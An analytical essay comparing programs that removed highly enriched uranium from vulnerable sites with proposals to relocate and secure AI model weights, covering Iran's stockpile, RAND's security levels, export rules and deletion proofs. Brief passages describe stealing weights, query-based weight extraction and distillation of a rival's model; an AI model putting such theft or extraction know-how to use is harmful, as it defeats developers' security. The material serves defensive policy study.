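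In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to stop the fighting and negotiate a final deal within 60 days. They agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium by a method still to be negotiated, but set "downblending on site" under IAEA supervision as the minimum, according to the text in WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026).

American officials presented this as a great success. *US Says Iran Agrees To Dilute Uranium Under Peace Deal* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that one told reporters Iran was agreeing to destroy its stockpile. *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* (DeCamp, 2026), published by Antiwar.com, which opposes American military action, says Washington had dropped its demand to remove the uranium. It adds that Iran had offered to dilute its 60 percent uranium before the war, according to Oman's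 foreign minister, who was mediating. If so, the United States obtained roughly what had been available in February. The word "minimum" left room to ask for more in the final talks.

The effect of dilution would have depended on the enrichment of the final product, which the published wording does not give. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units, and most of it goes into the early stages. The table assumes that Iran mixes the uranium with natural uranium and that its centrifuges leave 0.3 percent uranium-235 in their waste.

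| Enrichment after dilution | Total uranium | Share of the work toward 90 percent already done |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent (no dilution) | 441 kg | about 98 percent |
| 19.75 percent | about 1,370 kg | about 90 percent |
| 3.67 percent | about 8,830 kg | about 64 percent |

Diluting the stock to 19.75 percent would turn it into low-enriched uranium, which a thief without centrifuges could not make into a bomb. It would be much less of an obstacle to a state with working centrifuges. Diluting it to 3.67 percent would hinder such a state more, but it would leave Iran with over 40 times as much uranium as the 2015 deal allowed, so returning to that cap would still have required Iran to export or sell most of the diluted uranium.

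The agreement collapsed within a month over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Its 60-day term ended on August 17 without the planned peace talks taking place, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026).

### Iran's refusals in the autumn of 2026

Iranian officials have since ruled out any transfer abroad. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, wrote in October that not a gram would leave the country. Mint reports that he called the stock "a major asset and national wealth" for domestic use. The foreign ministry also rejected a transfer on November 9, according to *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran’s agenda* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports that Rezaei said two days later that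 Iran had informed Moscow of its decision.

Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi was more flexible. In an interview reported on November 21 by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (*Аббас Арагчи*, 2026), he said that Iran would negotiate over its 60 percent uranium as part of a broader agreement but would not ship it out. His position is compatible with dilution on site, which Iran had accepted as a minimum in June. That arrangement would not have satisfied South Africa, which refused dilution as well as removal.

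Both dilution and removal would have to begin with an inventory, and Iran will not allow one. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the damaged sites. The day before, Iran, China and Russia had linked inspections to a complete end to hostilities and guarantees against new attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial strongly critical of Iran, quotes Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, as saying that the IAEA could not demand inspections until it condemned the attacks. As of early December 2026, nobody outside Iran could say how much of the uranium had survived or where all of it was.

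### Uranium in the path of a war

Ukraine's removal looks wise in hindsight. Russian troops entered Kharkiv days after the invasion began, and shells later struck the institute that had held the 75 kilograms of HEU. The police and soldiers who would have answered an alarm at the institute were fighting a war. Had the uranium still been there, the staff would have had to guard it under bombardment, move it along roads under attack or leave it. Russian forces occupied the nuclear sites at Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia within weeks of the invasion.

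Libya's case supports the same point. Its last HEU left 14 months before the uprising of February 2011, after which rival governments and militias divided the country. In 2023 IAEA inspectors found that about 2.5 tons of the natural uranium left behind was missing from a site outside the government's control. An eastern armed force then said it had recovered the drums nearby. Natural uranium is of little use to terrorists, but the loss of a few kilograms of HEU from the same site would have been far more serious.

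Iran shows what can happen when a stock is still in place at the start of a war. The bombing left Iran's uranium unaccounted for and ended the inspections that had tracked it. The comparison with Ukraine is limited, because Israel and the United States gave Iran's nuclear program as a reason for attacking, whereas Ukraine had given up its HEU ten years before the full invasion.

Nobody in 2010 chose removal because they foresaw the shelling of Kharkiv, so the case shows that removal, unlike a vault, also covers dangers its designers never considered. No one can know whether thieves or soldiers would have taken the uranium, so the size of that advantage can't be measured. The case also provides no evidence about protection from the recipient, since the HEU went to Russia.

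The 234 kilograms of nuclear material that Ukraine gave up from its research institutes were not weapons. Turning them into weapons would have taken time, expertise and a break with the IAEA that Russia could have used as a pretext. People who argue that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear material to deter Russia confuse this bargain with the one in the 1990s, when Ukraine gave up warheads. Those warheads might have deterred an attack if Ukraine had gained control of them, but it was uncertain whether it could.

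Libya gave up its weapons program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. In March of that year, Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, said publicly that Gaddafi had been foolish to hand over his nuclear equipment. American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei in February 2026, and his successors are unlikely to have concluded from this that he was wrong.

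### The fairness objection

South Africa and other states in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, have long objected that donors hold other countries to a different standard than themselves. The material that the U.S. Global Threat Reduction Initiative removed or disposed of from 2009 through 2013 weighed about 0.2 percent as much as the highly enriched uranium outside the United States. The United States held 585,600 kilograms of it in 2013, by its own declaration. Most of this uranium is military, but the nuclear security summits of 2010 to 2016 dealt mainly with civilian stocks.

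The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the objection stronger. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised in return to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The treaty allows members to hold HEU under inspection. Governments asked to give it up are therefore being asked for more than they agreed to, and they think the nuclear powers have not kept their own promise.

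Donors can reasonably argue that the risk of theft depends on the site, not on a country's share of the world's uranium, because a thief needs only one badly guarded building. But this argument supports action only where security is poor. After the United States had paid for upgrades at Pelindaba, South Africa could fairly ask why its uranium was still a special danger. It could also point to the three protesters who reached the HEU building at the US Y-12 plant in 2012.

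Defenders also point to what the nuclear powers have given up. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia had diluted 500 metric tons of weapons HEU by 2013 and sold the product to the United States as power reactor fuel. The United States reduced its HEU stock by about 155 metric tons between 1996 and 2013. Those amounts are far larger than everything GTRI removed. These reductions do not fully answer the complaint, because both countries kept enough HEU for tens of thousands of weapons and the United States still runs five civilian reactors on weapons-grade fuel.

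The objection that the rules are unequal is more convincing from some holders than from others. South Africa destroyed its own bombs, so it can ask others to do the same. Pakistan has little standing to object because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and makes highly enriched uranium for weapons. Belarus stopped its removals because of sanctions, not the size of other countries' arsenals. Iran has a real grievance about the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018, but that does not explain why a civilian program needs uranium enriched to 60 percent, a question Vice President JD Vance has raised.

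The United States could have made holders more willing to give up their stocks by converting its own reactors first, or by accepting the same IAEA inspections at its civilian highly enriched uranium sites that it expected elsewhere. Neither step would have changed how easily someone could steal the holders' stocks.

### What holders received

| Holder | What left | What the holder received or expected |
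|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 6.3 kg of American-supplied HEU in 2011, none of its own | security upgrades at Pelindaba |
| Belarus | about 85 kg of HEU in 2010 | technical help and a place at the 2012 summit |
| Pakistan | nothing | nothing for the fuel |
| Libya | about 5 kg of HEU in 2009 | a message from Clinton, after earlier help to convert its reactor |
| Ukraine | about 234 kg of HEU, 2010 to 2012 | LEU fuel, a $73 million neutron source and praise at two summits |
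| Iran | more than 11 tons of LEU in 2015 | natural uranium and sanctions relief |

What holders got in return was not proportional to the weight of the uranium they gave up. When Libya held up the smallest shipment in the table, the US secretary of state responded. Kazakhstan gave up far more in 1994 for ordinary aid. Holders bargained on the basis of how much the uranium mattered to the donor, and a government that needed good relations with Washington could accept a modest sum.

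Fuel was the most reliable compensation. A reactor operator could keep using low-enriched uranium in the core whatever happened between the two governments afterward. Buildings took longer and could not be moved out of danger, as the Kharkiv scientists learned. Diplomatic standing lost its value fastest. Yanukovych fled Ukraine in 2014, less than two years after other leaders congratulated him at the Seoul summit, and by the end of that March the Budapest Memorandum's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had failed.

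Libya and Iran also did not trust the other side enough to ship first and settle the payment later, as Kazakhstan had in 1994. In June 2026 Iran wanted access to its frozen funds on signing the memorandum, according to Iran International's *Reformist figure says Iran-US understanding reflects ‘revenge’ for wartime losses*. American officials said that they would release money only as Iran took concrete steps, including on its nuclear program, and that sanctions relief would depend on verifiable concessions such as disposing of its HEU. The United States issued waivers for Iranian oil exports but had rescinded them by the time the deadline passed, according to Boxerman's *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal*.

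## Moving model weights to safer places: existing rules and proposals

Most holders of HEU could not make more if they gave it up. A developer that deletes its model weights from one data center can keep copies at another, so it loses only the ability to use them at the first site. That can still be a serious loss if the site has cheap electricity, spare chips or customers nearby.

### Where the weights are

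A developer trains a frontier model on a very large cluster of specialized chips, which adjust the model's weights over weeks or months. The developer saves copies during training so that it can restart after a failure. When training ends, it copies the weights to the data centers that answer users' questions, where every group of chips running the model needs a copy in memory. Researchers keep more copies for experiments and safety tests.

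Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* reports that RAND, an American research organization, identified five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, public use through an application programming interface (API), and installation on a customer's premises. An API lets outside programs send requests to the model and get answers. Public use probably accounts for most copies of the weights, since a popular model has to run on many machines at once.

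Model weights are attractive to thieves because they cost far less to use than to make. RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, a thief with a stolen copy of GPT-4 could have generated at least 15 trillion tokens for what it cost to train. These prices are out of date, but the gap between training and running costs explains why RAND concentrated on the weights.

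### Three measures that relocation can mean

A government can keep weights out of certain countries. A developer can reduce the number of places that have a copy, or hold the weights at a few hardened sites and let everyone else use the model remotely.

People who call for "moving" weights may have any of these in mind, and doing one does not accomplish the others. A company that obeyed an export ban could still have dozens of badly guarded copies at home. It could also delete all but one copy and keep that one in a country whose government might later demand access.

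Keeping weights at hardened sites and giving users remote access most closely resembles the uranium removals. Remote access serves as the substitute, as low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel did for reactor operators. An export ban gives users no substitute unless the developer also sells remote access. Reducing the number of copies may affect only the developer's own staff.

### RAND's advice to cut the number of copies

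RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. It set out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one below. The upper four make these demands on storage, among many others:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Storage of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | outsiders using common methods | all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access |
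| 3 | criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | dedicated devices, which staff use only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a network with no outside connection, except for weights in production use |

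Centralizing the copies comes early because the other measures depend on it. A security team cannot watch or lock down a copy it does not know about. RAND also pointed out that attackers can steal weights from a second, less secure copy even when security is otherwise comprehensive.

A company can keep fewer copies of a model's weights without restricting use of the model. RAND found that most people who work with a model do not need to read the whole file, so a company can give its own researchers remote access through an interface that answers their requests without handing over the weights. OpenAI already applied this principle to outsiders in October 2023. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, it stated that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models beyond itself and Microsoft, so everyone else had to use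 the API.

The experts agreed less about the stricter levels. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

RAND's experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the system. Some considered such limits extremely useful, and others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The idea relies on the weight files being terabytes in size. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 1 megabyte a second, copying them all would take about 23 days, which gives the operator time to notice. The same limit would allow roughly 170,000 words of ordinary text a second. That is enough for a laboratory but probably too little for a data center serving a very popular chatbot, so both groups of experts could be right about different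 sites.

### A hardened site for a few users

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve security level 5. Developers wanted their models online at all hours, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called for new hardware and expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

Two years later, in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND proposed a level 5 facility that it thought could be built with proven technology. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The design connects separate parts of the facility with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods on the most critical components, proving mathematically that each one does what its specification requires and nothing else.

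Much of the change in RAND's assessment comes from a narrower goal. The proposed centers would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter. RAND accepted that these constraints rule out most ordinary uses, and recommended the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The centers still needed detailed design and prototypes, which RAND urged interested parties to begin.

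A public chatbot could not easily move into such a center, because its users expect it to search the web and its developer updates it frequently. This limits the third measure, since the copies that serve the public are the most numerous and the hardest to isolate.

Hardened sites also don't protect what the developer's staff know. A separate RAND report on algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make training more efficient, found that they are harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely through an organization. RAND thought developers could still reduce the risk substantially. But a rival that learned a company's methods and had enough chips could train a similar model without stealing the weights.

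### Los Alamos, 2025

A frontier developer has already put its weights on a government computer at a nuclear weapons laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced in January that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3. Researchers at Los Alamos share the supercomputer with colleagues at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two laboratories that NNSA oversees. OpenAI has also confirmed the deployment.

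Neither announcement mentions the weights or how they got there. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, from April 2026, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. The reporter visited the laboratory in January 2026, so he was presumably repeating what others had told him. Even without the briefcase account, Vox's description of the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet implies that the weights are inside it, since the model could not run there otherwise.

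The o3 weights travelled to Los Alamos, an NNSA site, under guard and in sealed containers, somewhat like the uranium in Project Sapphire. Sapphire emptied a warehouse in Kazakhstan, but OpenAI kept its own copies of o3 and went on serving customers from them, so the delivery added a place from which someone could steal the model. The delivery was meant to let scientists use o3 with secret data that could not leave the laboratory, and nobody presented it as a way to make the weights safer.

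The Venado supercomputer is a small example of several institutions sharing a model at one guarded site, and it shows a drawback of doing so. According to Vox, Venado at first served many kinds of research, but its move to the secure network cut off a number of unclassified projects. That was a major reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work. A developer that moved its models into a few isolated sites could expect similar pressure from users who lost access to open others.

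Little is publicly known about how Los Alamos guards its copy of o3, and the 2012 break-in at Y-12 is a reason not to assume that the lab guards it well.

### The American rule on exporting weights

The United States came close to controlling which countries could receive model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports, issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly dealt with advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights.

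The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a company would have needed a license to send such weights to any country, and BIS would have presumed that it should refuse. The rule also covered some closed models produced abroad, because many foreign developers train on chips made with American technology. It did not cover published weights, since a license requirement can do little to control files that anyone can download.

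Under a rule like this, copying the weights to a data center in another country is an export, but answering a foreign customer from a machine in the United States sends only the answer abroad. The rule would therefore have given developers a reason to keep their best models in the United States and sell remote access abroad, without officials having to judge the security of any building.

BIS never enforced the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would formally withdraw and replace the rule, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* by the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe described the control on weights as the first of its kind. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status".

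Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out that BIS's announcement had not specifically addressed what would happen to the control on model weights, although it was part of the rule being withdrawn. The objections BIS listed were about commerce and diplomacy, and it did not claim that weights were safe wherever companies chose to put them.

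The complaint about second-tier countries resembles South Africa's objection to unequal nuclear rules, but this one came from the government that had written the rule. Any rule that lets only some countries hold frontier weights will offend the others, including friendly governments with well-guarded data centers. Judging each site would be fairer and would give a better measure of the risk of theft, but officials would have to inspect the sites repeatedly.

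### The case for building abroad

In the same month that his administration dropped the rule, President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers there, according to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Google's philanthropic arm helped pay for the Brookings project.

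The main reason to build AI data centers abroad is electricity. The largest ones need gigawatts, and in parts of the United States connecting to the grid takes years. Permits and shortages of equipment and skilled workers cause further delays. Local opposition is also growing. Some counties have stopped approving new data centers, and several states are considering moratoriums. Other governments offer plentiful energy, quick approval and subsidies. Investors in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia also bring capital, which matters to developers that depend on private money.

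Brookings noted, however, that the United States still gets power to new data centers faster than nearly any other country. Some American developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by building their own power plants next to their data centers, although they then compete for scarce gas turbines. These facts weaken the argument that frontier developers have no choice but to go abroad, but the United States may still be unable to supply everything the industry wants.

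Being close to users is a separate advantage, mainly for inference. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a request from the Gulf to Virginia and back, some 22,000 kilometers, spends at least a tenth of a second in transit. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer will hardly notice. The delay matters more in a spoken conversation, or when a program exchanges many messages with the model to finish one task. No customer is waiting during training, which Brookings described as far less dependent on location.

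The balance between training and inference affects how many copies of the weights exist. Brookings cited the International Energy Agency's judgment that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", and a McKinsey projection that inference will need more energy than training from 2027. A 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, a research group, found the trend less clear, because growing demand could also lead developers to train larger models. If inference does dominate, developers will want more copies of their weights in more places, whereas RAND advised keeping fewer copies in fewer places.

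### Drones over the data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the war with the United States and Israel began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East. Amazon confirmed damage to the buildings and power interruptions, and the fire suppression systems also caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

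If a developer has other copies of its weights, it loses only equipment and service when a missile or drone destroys one, so the attacks matter more for deciding where to build expensive computers than where to keep secrets. Weights could be stolen if soldiers or looters reached the machines before the operator erased them, which would be easier at a damaged site with no power and few staff. Brookings reported no such theft from the March attacks.

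The attacks also showed that the usual defenses of a data center are barely designed for war. Operators can reinforce buildings, put them underground, jam drones or pay for air defense. Brookings warned that these measures are costly and may not hold against a sustained attack by cheap drones or an attack on the power supply outside the fence. It added that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a building's physical safety. Brookings fears that the United States might have to defend the sites itself if developers concentrated their training clusters abroad.

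### Which workloads belong in which countries

Brookings asked "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions and under what conditions"; it did not argue that frontier AI infrastructure should stay in the United States. It planned to publish a way of comparing the risks over the following nine months. Its August paper describes the problem but does not estimate how likely any of the dangers are, so it is more useful as a list of questions than as a guide to individual sites.

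Two of its concerns would remain even if a foreign site had excellent guards. A host government, even a close ally, may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Host governments could also gain leverage if American AI came to depend on facilities in their countries, since moving out would be slow and expensive. Libya briefly used seven casks of uranium to get Washington's attention, and a government with a large share of a developer's computing capacity on its territory would have much more to bargain with.

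The case for keeping training and research sites at home is strong unless the electricity isn't available there. These sites hold the newest weights, along with the code, data and methods behind them, and they gain nothing from being near customers. Losing an older model that rivals have already matched would matter much less, so a developer could reasonably run it close to its users almost anywhere with decent security.

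The newest model is difficult to keep at home when foreign customers want quick answers from it. A developer could run a smaller model near those customers and forward only the hard requests to a hardened site at home. It could also put the full model abroad and rely on confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on it, so that the people who run the building cannot simply read the weights out of memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step for securing weights, but it was not ready for production at the time. Like the vaults at foreign reactors, it would protect the material but leave the host in possession of the building.

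### Who would pay

Donors could pay for uranium to be removed because many holders were poor or no longer used it. Gulf countries, by contrast, are investing their own money to attract frontier data centers, so cash would mean little to them. A donor that wanted model weights kept elsewhere would have to offer these countries something they valued more than a local site. The obvious candidate is reliable remote access to the models, perhaps with a guaranteed share of computing capacity.

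Few poorer countries could afford a frontier data center, so their main concern would be the price of remote access. A donor could subsidize access for their universities and hospitals, much as the United States paid to ship fuel from low-income countries, and this might cost less than securing a building. But the subsidy would have to continue indefinitely, while uranium has to be shipped only once. Governments would also have to trust the provider not to cut off access in a later dispute. Iran had much the same fear in 2009, when it refused to ship out its uranium before receiving fuel in return.

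A rule requiring a hardened site would favor the largest firms over smaller developers, because dedicated devices, guards and a security team experienced with state hackers are expensive whatever the size of the company. Governments could let smaller developers rent space at a shared site and charge them according to their income. A high fixed fee would give a small company a reason to keep its weights where they were, just as the American minimum charge per shipment gave wealthy operators with small stocks of uranium a reason to keep them.

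## Where the comparison between uranium and model weights holds and fails

After the last HEU leaves a reactor site, nobody can steal any there. Sending a model's weights to a safer data center does not remove them from the old one, because a computer transfers a file by copying it. The old site remains a target until someone erases every copy there, including backups, copies in the memory of running machines and files that researchers saved for their own experiments.

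### Every copy is a whole model

As an invented example, suppose a developer keeps the same weights at five sites. In a given year, thieves have a 2 percent chance of success at each of four sites and a 10 percent chance at the fifth. If the risks are independent, the chance of no theft is 0.98⁴ × 0.90, or 83.0 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is 17.0 percent.

| What the developer does | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
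|---|---|
| Leaves all five sites as they are | 17.0 percent |
| Clears one of the four stronger sites | 15.3 percent |
| Upgrades the weak site to match the others | 9.6 percent |
| Clears the weak site completely | 7.8 percent |
| Clears the weak site but misses one copy there | 17.0 percent |
| Misses one copy there and withdraws the guards, doubling the risk to 20 percent | 26.2 percent |

Clearing the weak site more than halves the risk. Upgrading it achieves about four-fifths of that reduction and lets the site keep working, so removal has only a small advantage if the upgrade succeeds. One undeclared copy left there cancels the benefit of clearing the site and can even leave the developer worse off, since a company has little reason to keep guarding a building that officially holds no weights.

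A thief who robs a uranium site gets only the uranium stored there. GTRI removed 18 of its 29 highest-priority stocks by January 2015, which was progress because it put that uranium out of thieves' reach. A developer that deleted 18 of 29 copies of a model would make theft less likely, but a thief who reached any of the other 11 would still get the whole model.

The example also assumes that a break-in at one site does not change the chance of a break-in at the others. If all five sites run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to enter every one, and reducing the number of sites would then help much less.

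### What a proof of deletion can show

Broadbent and Islam (2019) explained in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* that someone who holds ordinary data cannot prove that they deleted it, because they could have copied it first. According to *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020), a deletion certificate for such data would show only that one copy was gone.

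Unlike ordinary digital data, quantum states cannot in general be copied. Broadbent and Islam showed how to encrypt a message into such states. To produce a valid deletion certificate, the recipient must measure the states in a way that destroys the message, so they cannot recover it even if they later learn the key.

Certified deletion protects against a recipient who does not yet have the key. A data center that runs a model has to decrypt the weights, and it then has ordinary numbers that it can copy. The method might suit an encrypted backup that nobody opens, but *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) points out that many existing schemes are very inefficient. Nobody has hardware that could store terabytes as quantum states, either.

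Another line of research focuses on the device instead of the data. In a proof of secure erasure, a verifier makes a device fill its memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen blocks of it. A device that answers correctly without help must be storing the random data, which leaves no room for anything else. Because a device could get the answers from an accomplice, earlier designs required isolating it, for example inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces this requirement with a time limit, so that answers from a distant accomplice arrive too late.

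Bursuc and colleagues designed their method for small, cheap devices, but a data center has thousands of machines with many terabytes of storage. Even if engineers adapted the method, it would cover only the machines the verifier knew about, so it would not reveal a drive that a technician had already taken home.

A developer can prepare for deletion by storing the weights only in encrypted form and keeping the keys in a few devices that never release them. Destroying the keys then makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten ones, but doesn't affect copies made while the weights were decrypted. Confidence that a site is clear therefore depends mostly on how well the developer controlled copying while the site was in use. Sites that never had such controls are probably the ones that most need clearing, but nobody can be sure that clearing them worked.

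### Why stolen weights leave no shortfall

An operator that measures its highly enriched uranium can discover that some is missing. Many inventories were poor, but inspectors in Libya noticed in 2023 that drums of natural uranium were gone. Thieves who copy a model leave the original in place, so a later inventory would still match the records. Encryption does not make the theft detectable, because a malicious server can always copy an ordinary encrypted file without anyone noticing, according to *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026).

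To detect a theft of model weights, the developer has to look for traces of the copying, such as unusual traffic leaving the building, or for signs that someone else is running the model. If it finds none, it still can't rule out a theft. This makes it hard to judge any security program for weights, whether it relies on relocation or on better guards. The absence of known thefts is much weaker evidence of security for a particular model than for shipments of highly enriched uranium, where a loss would probably have been noticed at the destination.

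### Surplus uranium and working models

Removal went most smoothly where nobody was using the uranium, and GTRI gave first priority to HEU that its holder no longer needed. A frontier model is in use all day, so deleting it from a site stops work there unless the users can reach it another way.

Governments' attitudes to nuclear weapons and AI also differ. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, mainly because most others weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against them, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Most governments therefore lost little that they wanted by giving up HEU. Very few have decided that they do not want AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, by the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (AI Frontiers, June 2025), makes AI's breadth of use its leading objection to nuclear comparisons.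 It notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses throughout the economy.

Developers have some surplus weights, such as retired models and the copies left over from training and experiments. A copy saved in the last days of training may be almost as good as the finished model, and few people need it once the model is in service. Developers lose little by deleting such copies, and doing so interrupts nobody, so these copies are the closest match to the unused fuel at Vinca or Tbilisi.

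Ownership makes relocation easier for weights than it was for uranium. Both the supplier and the holder had to agree before uranium could be repatriated. A developer normally owns its weights wherever they are, so it can erase its own copy from a rented data center abroad without asking the host government, though it has to trust the data center's owner not to have kept another. This advantage disappears once someone else has downloaded a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer then loses its usual controls over that copy.

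### A lead that shrinks

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so HEU that has spent thirty years in a vault is as useful to a bomb-maker as when it was put there. Model weights lose their usefulness much faster. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best models with published weights were about four months behind the best closed ones. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains very little by stealing the older one.

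The weights therefore need the strongest protection for only a short time. With the invented risks used above, the chance of a theft during four months is about 6.0 percent with all five sites and 2.7 percent without the weak one. A developer that relocates a model avoids a few months of risk and has to do it again for the next model, whereas a donor that removed HEU avoided decades of risk with one shipment.

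Open-weight models can lag further behind closed models in dangerous skills than they do on average. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how British and American government testers assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026. In tests on 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so on about 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

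The testers turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so paying customers would not have got the same results. But a thief would not face those safeguards either, so the test is a reasonable guide to what stolen weights could do. On this evidence, stealing a leading closed model in July 2026 would have given hackers abilities they could not get from downloadable models.

Horowitz and Kahn concluded from the gradual improvement of models that an AI model is useful roughly in proportion to how good it is, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. They allowed that a future superintelligent system might give its owner a lasting advantage, but considered this unproven. If they are right, AI has no threshold like the 25 kilograms of HEU that officials treat as enough for a bomb, and a government would have to choose fairly arbitrarily which models were dangerous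 enough to relocate.

Designing and building a highly secure data center is likely to take longer than the four-month lead, so a site that a government orders today will protect models that do not exist yet. Uranium programs, by contrast, could survey existing stocks and then arrange casks for them.

### Making the thing again

A terrorist group cannot enrich its own uranium, and most groups cannot train a frontier model from scratch. But a rival can sometimes imitate a frontier model by collecting its answers through ordinary use and training a smaller model on them, a process called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's o1 model, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Researchers have also recovered parts of an OpenAI model's weights by sending it queries. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study,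 told AI Frontiers that no reliable way was known to prevent such extraction from a model in public use.

Distillation copies a model's behavior but not its weights, and the copy may be weaker than the original. A provider can also limit queries and watch for suspicious patterns. Still, a competitor could use any answer from a model as training material, while LEU fuel brings an operator closer to a bomb only if the operator has the specialized plants needed to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from the used fuel.

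### Is a model more like uranium or like a bomb design?

Supporters of nuclear comparisons tend to base them on chips rather than weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that governments can detect and measure frontier training because it needs huge, expensive data centers. He also counted only one to three manufacturers for many steps in making AI chips, compared with 6 to 59 for each item that nuclear exporters control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if governments prepared early and based the checks on chips.

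Critics doubt that the bottleneck will last. Horowitz and Kahn pointed to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and expected Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Belfield wrote that his own proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms made huge training runs unnecessary. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objected that the spread of AI is much harder to limit than that of nuclear weapons because dozens of firms and countries are developing it.

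The evidence suggests that the comparison with uranium holds better for training AI models than for their weights. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, which argues for controlling chips, acknowledges that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats the consequences of AI as comparable to those of nuclear technology, but it also warns that models spread cheaply once their weights are out.

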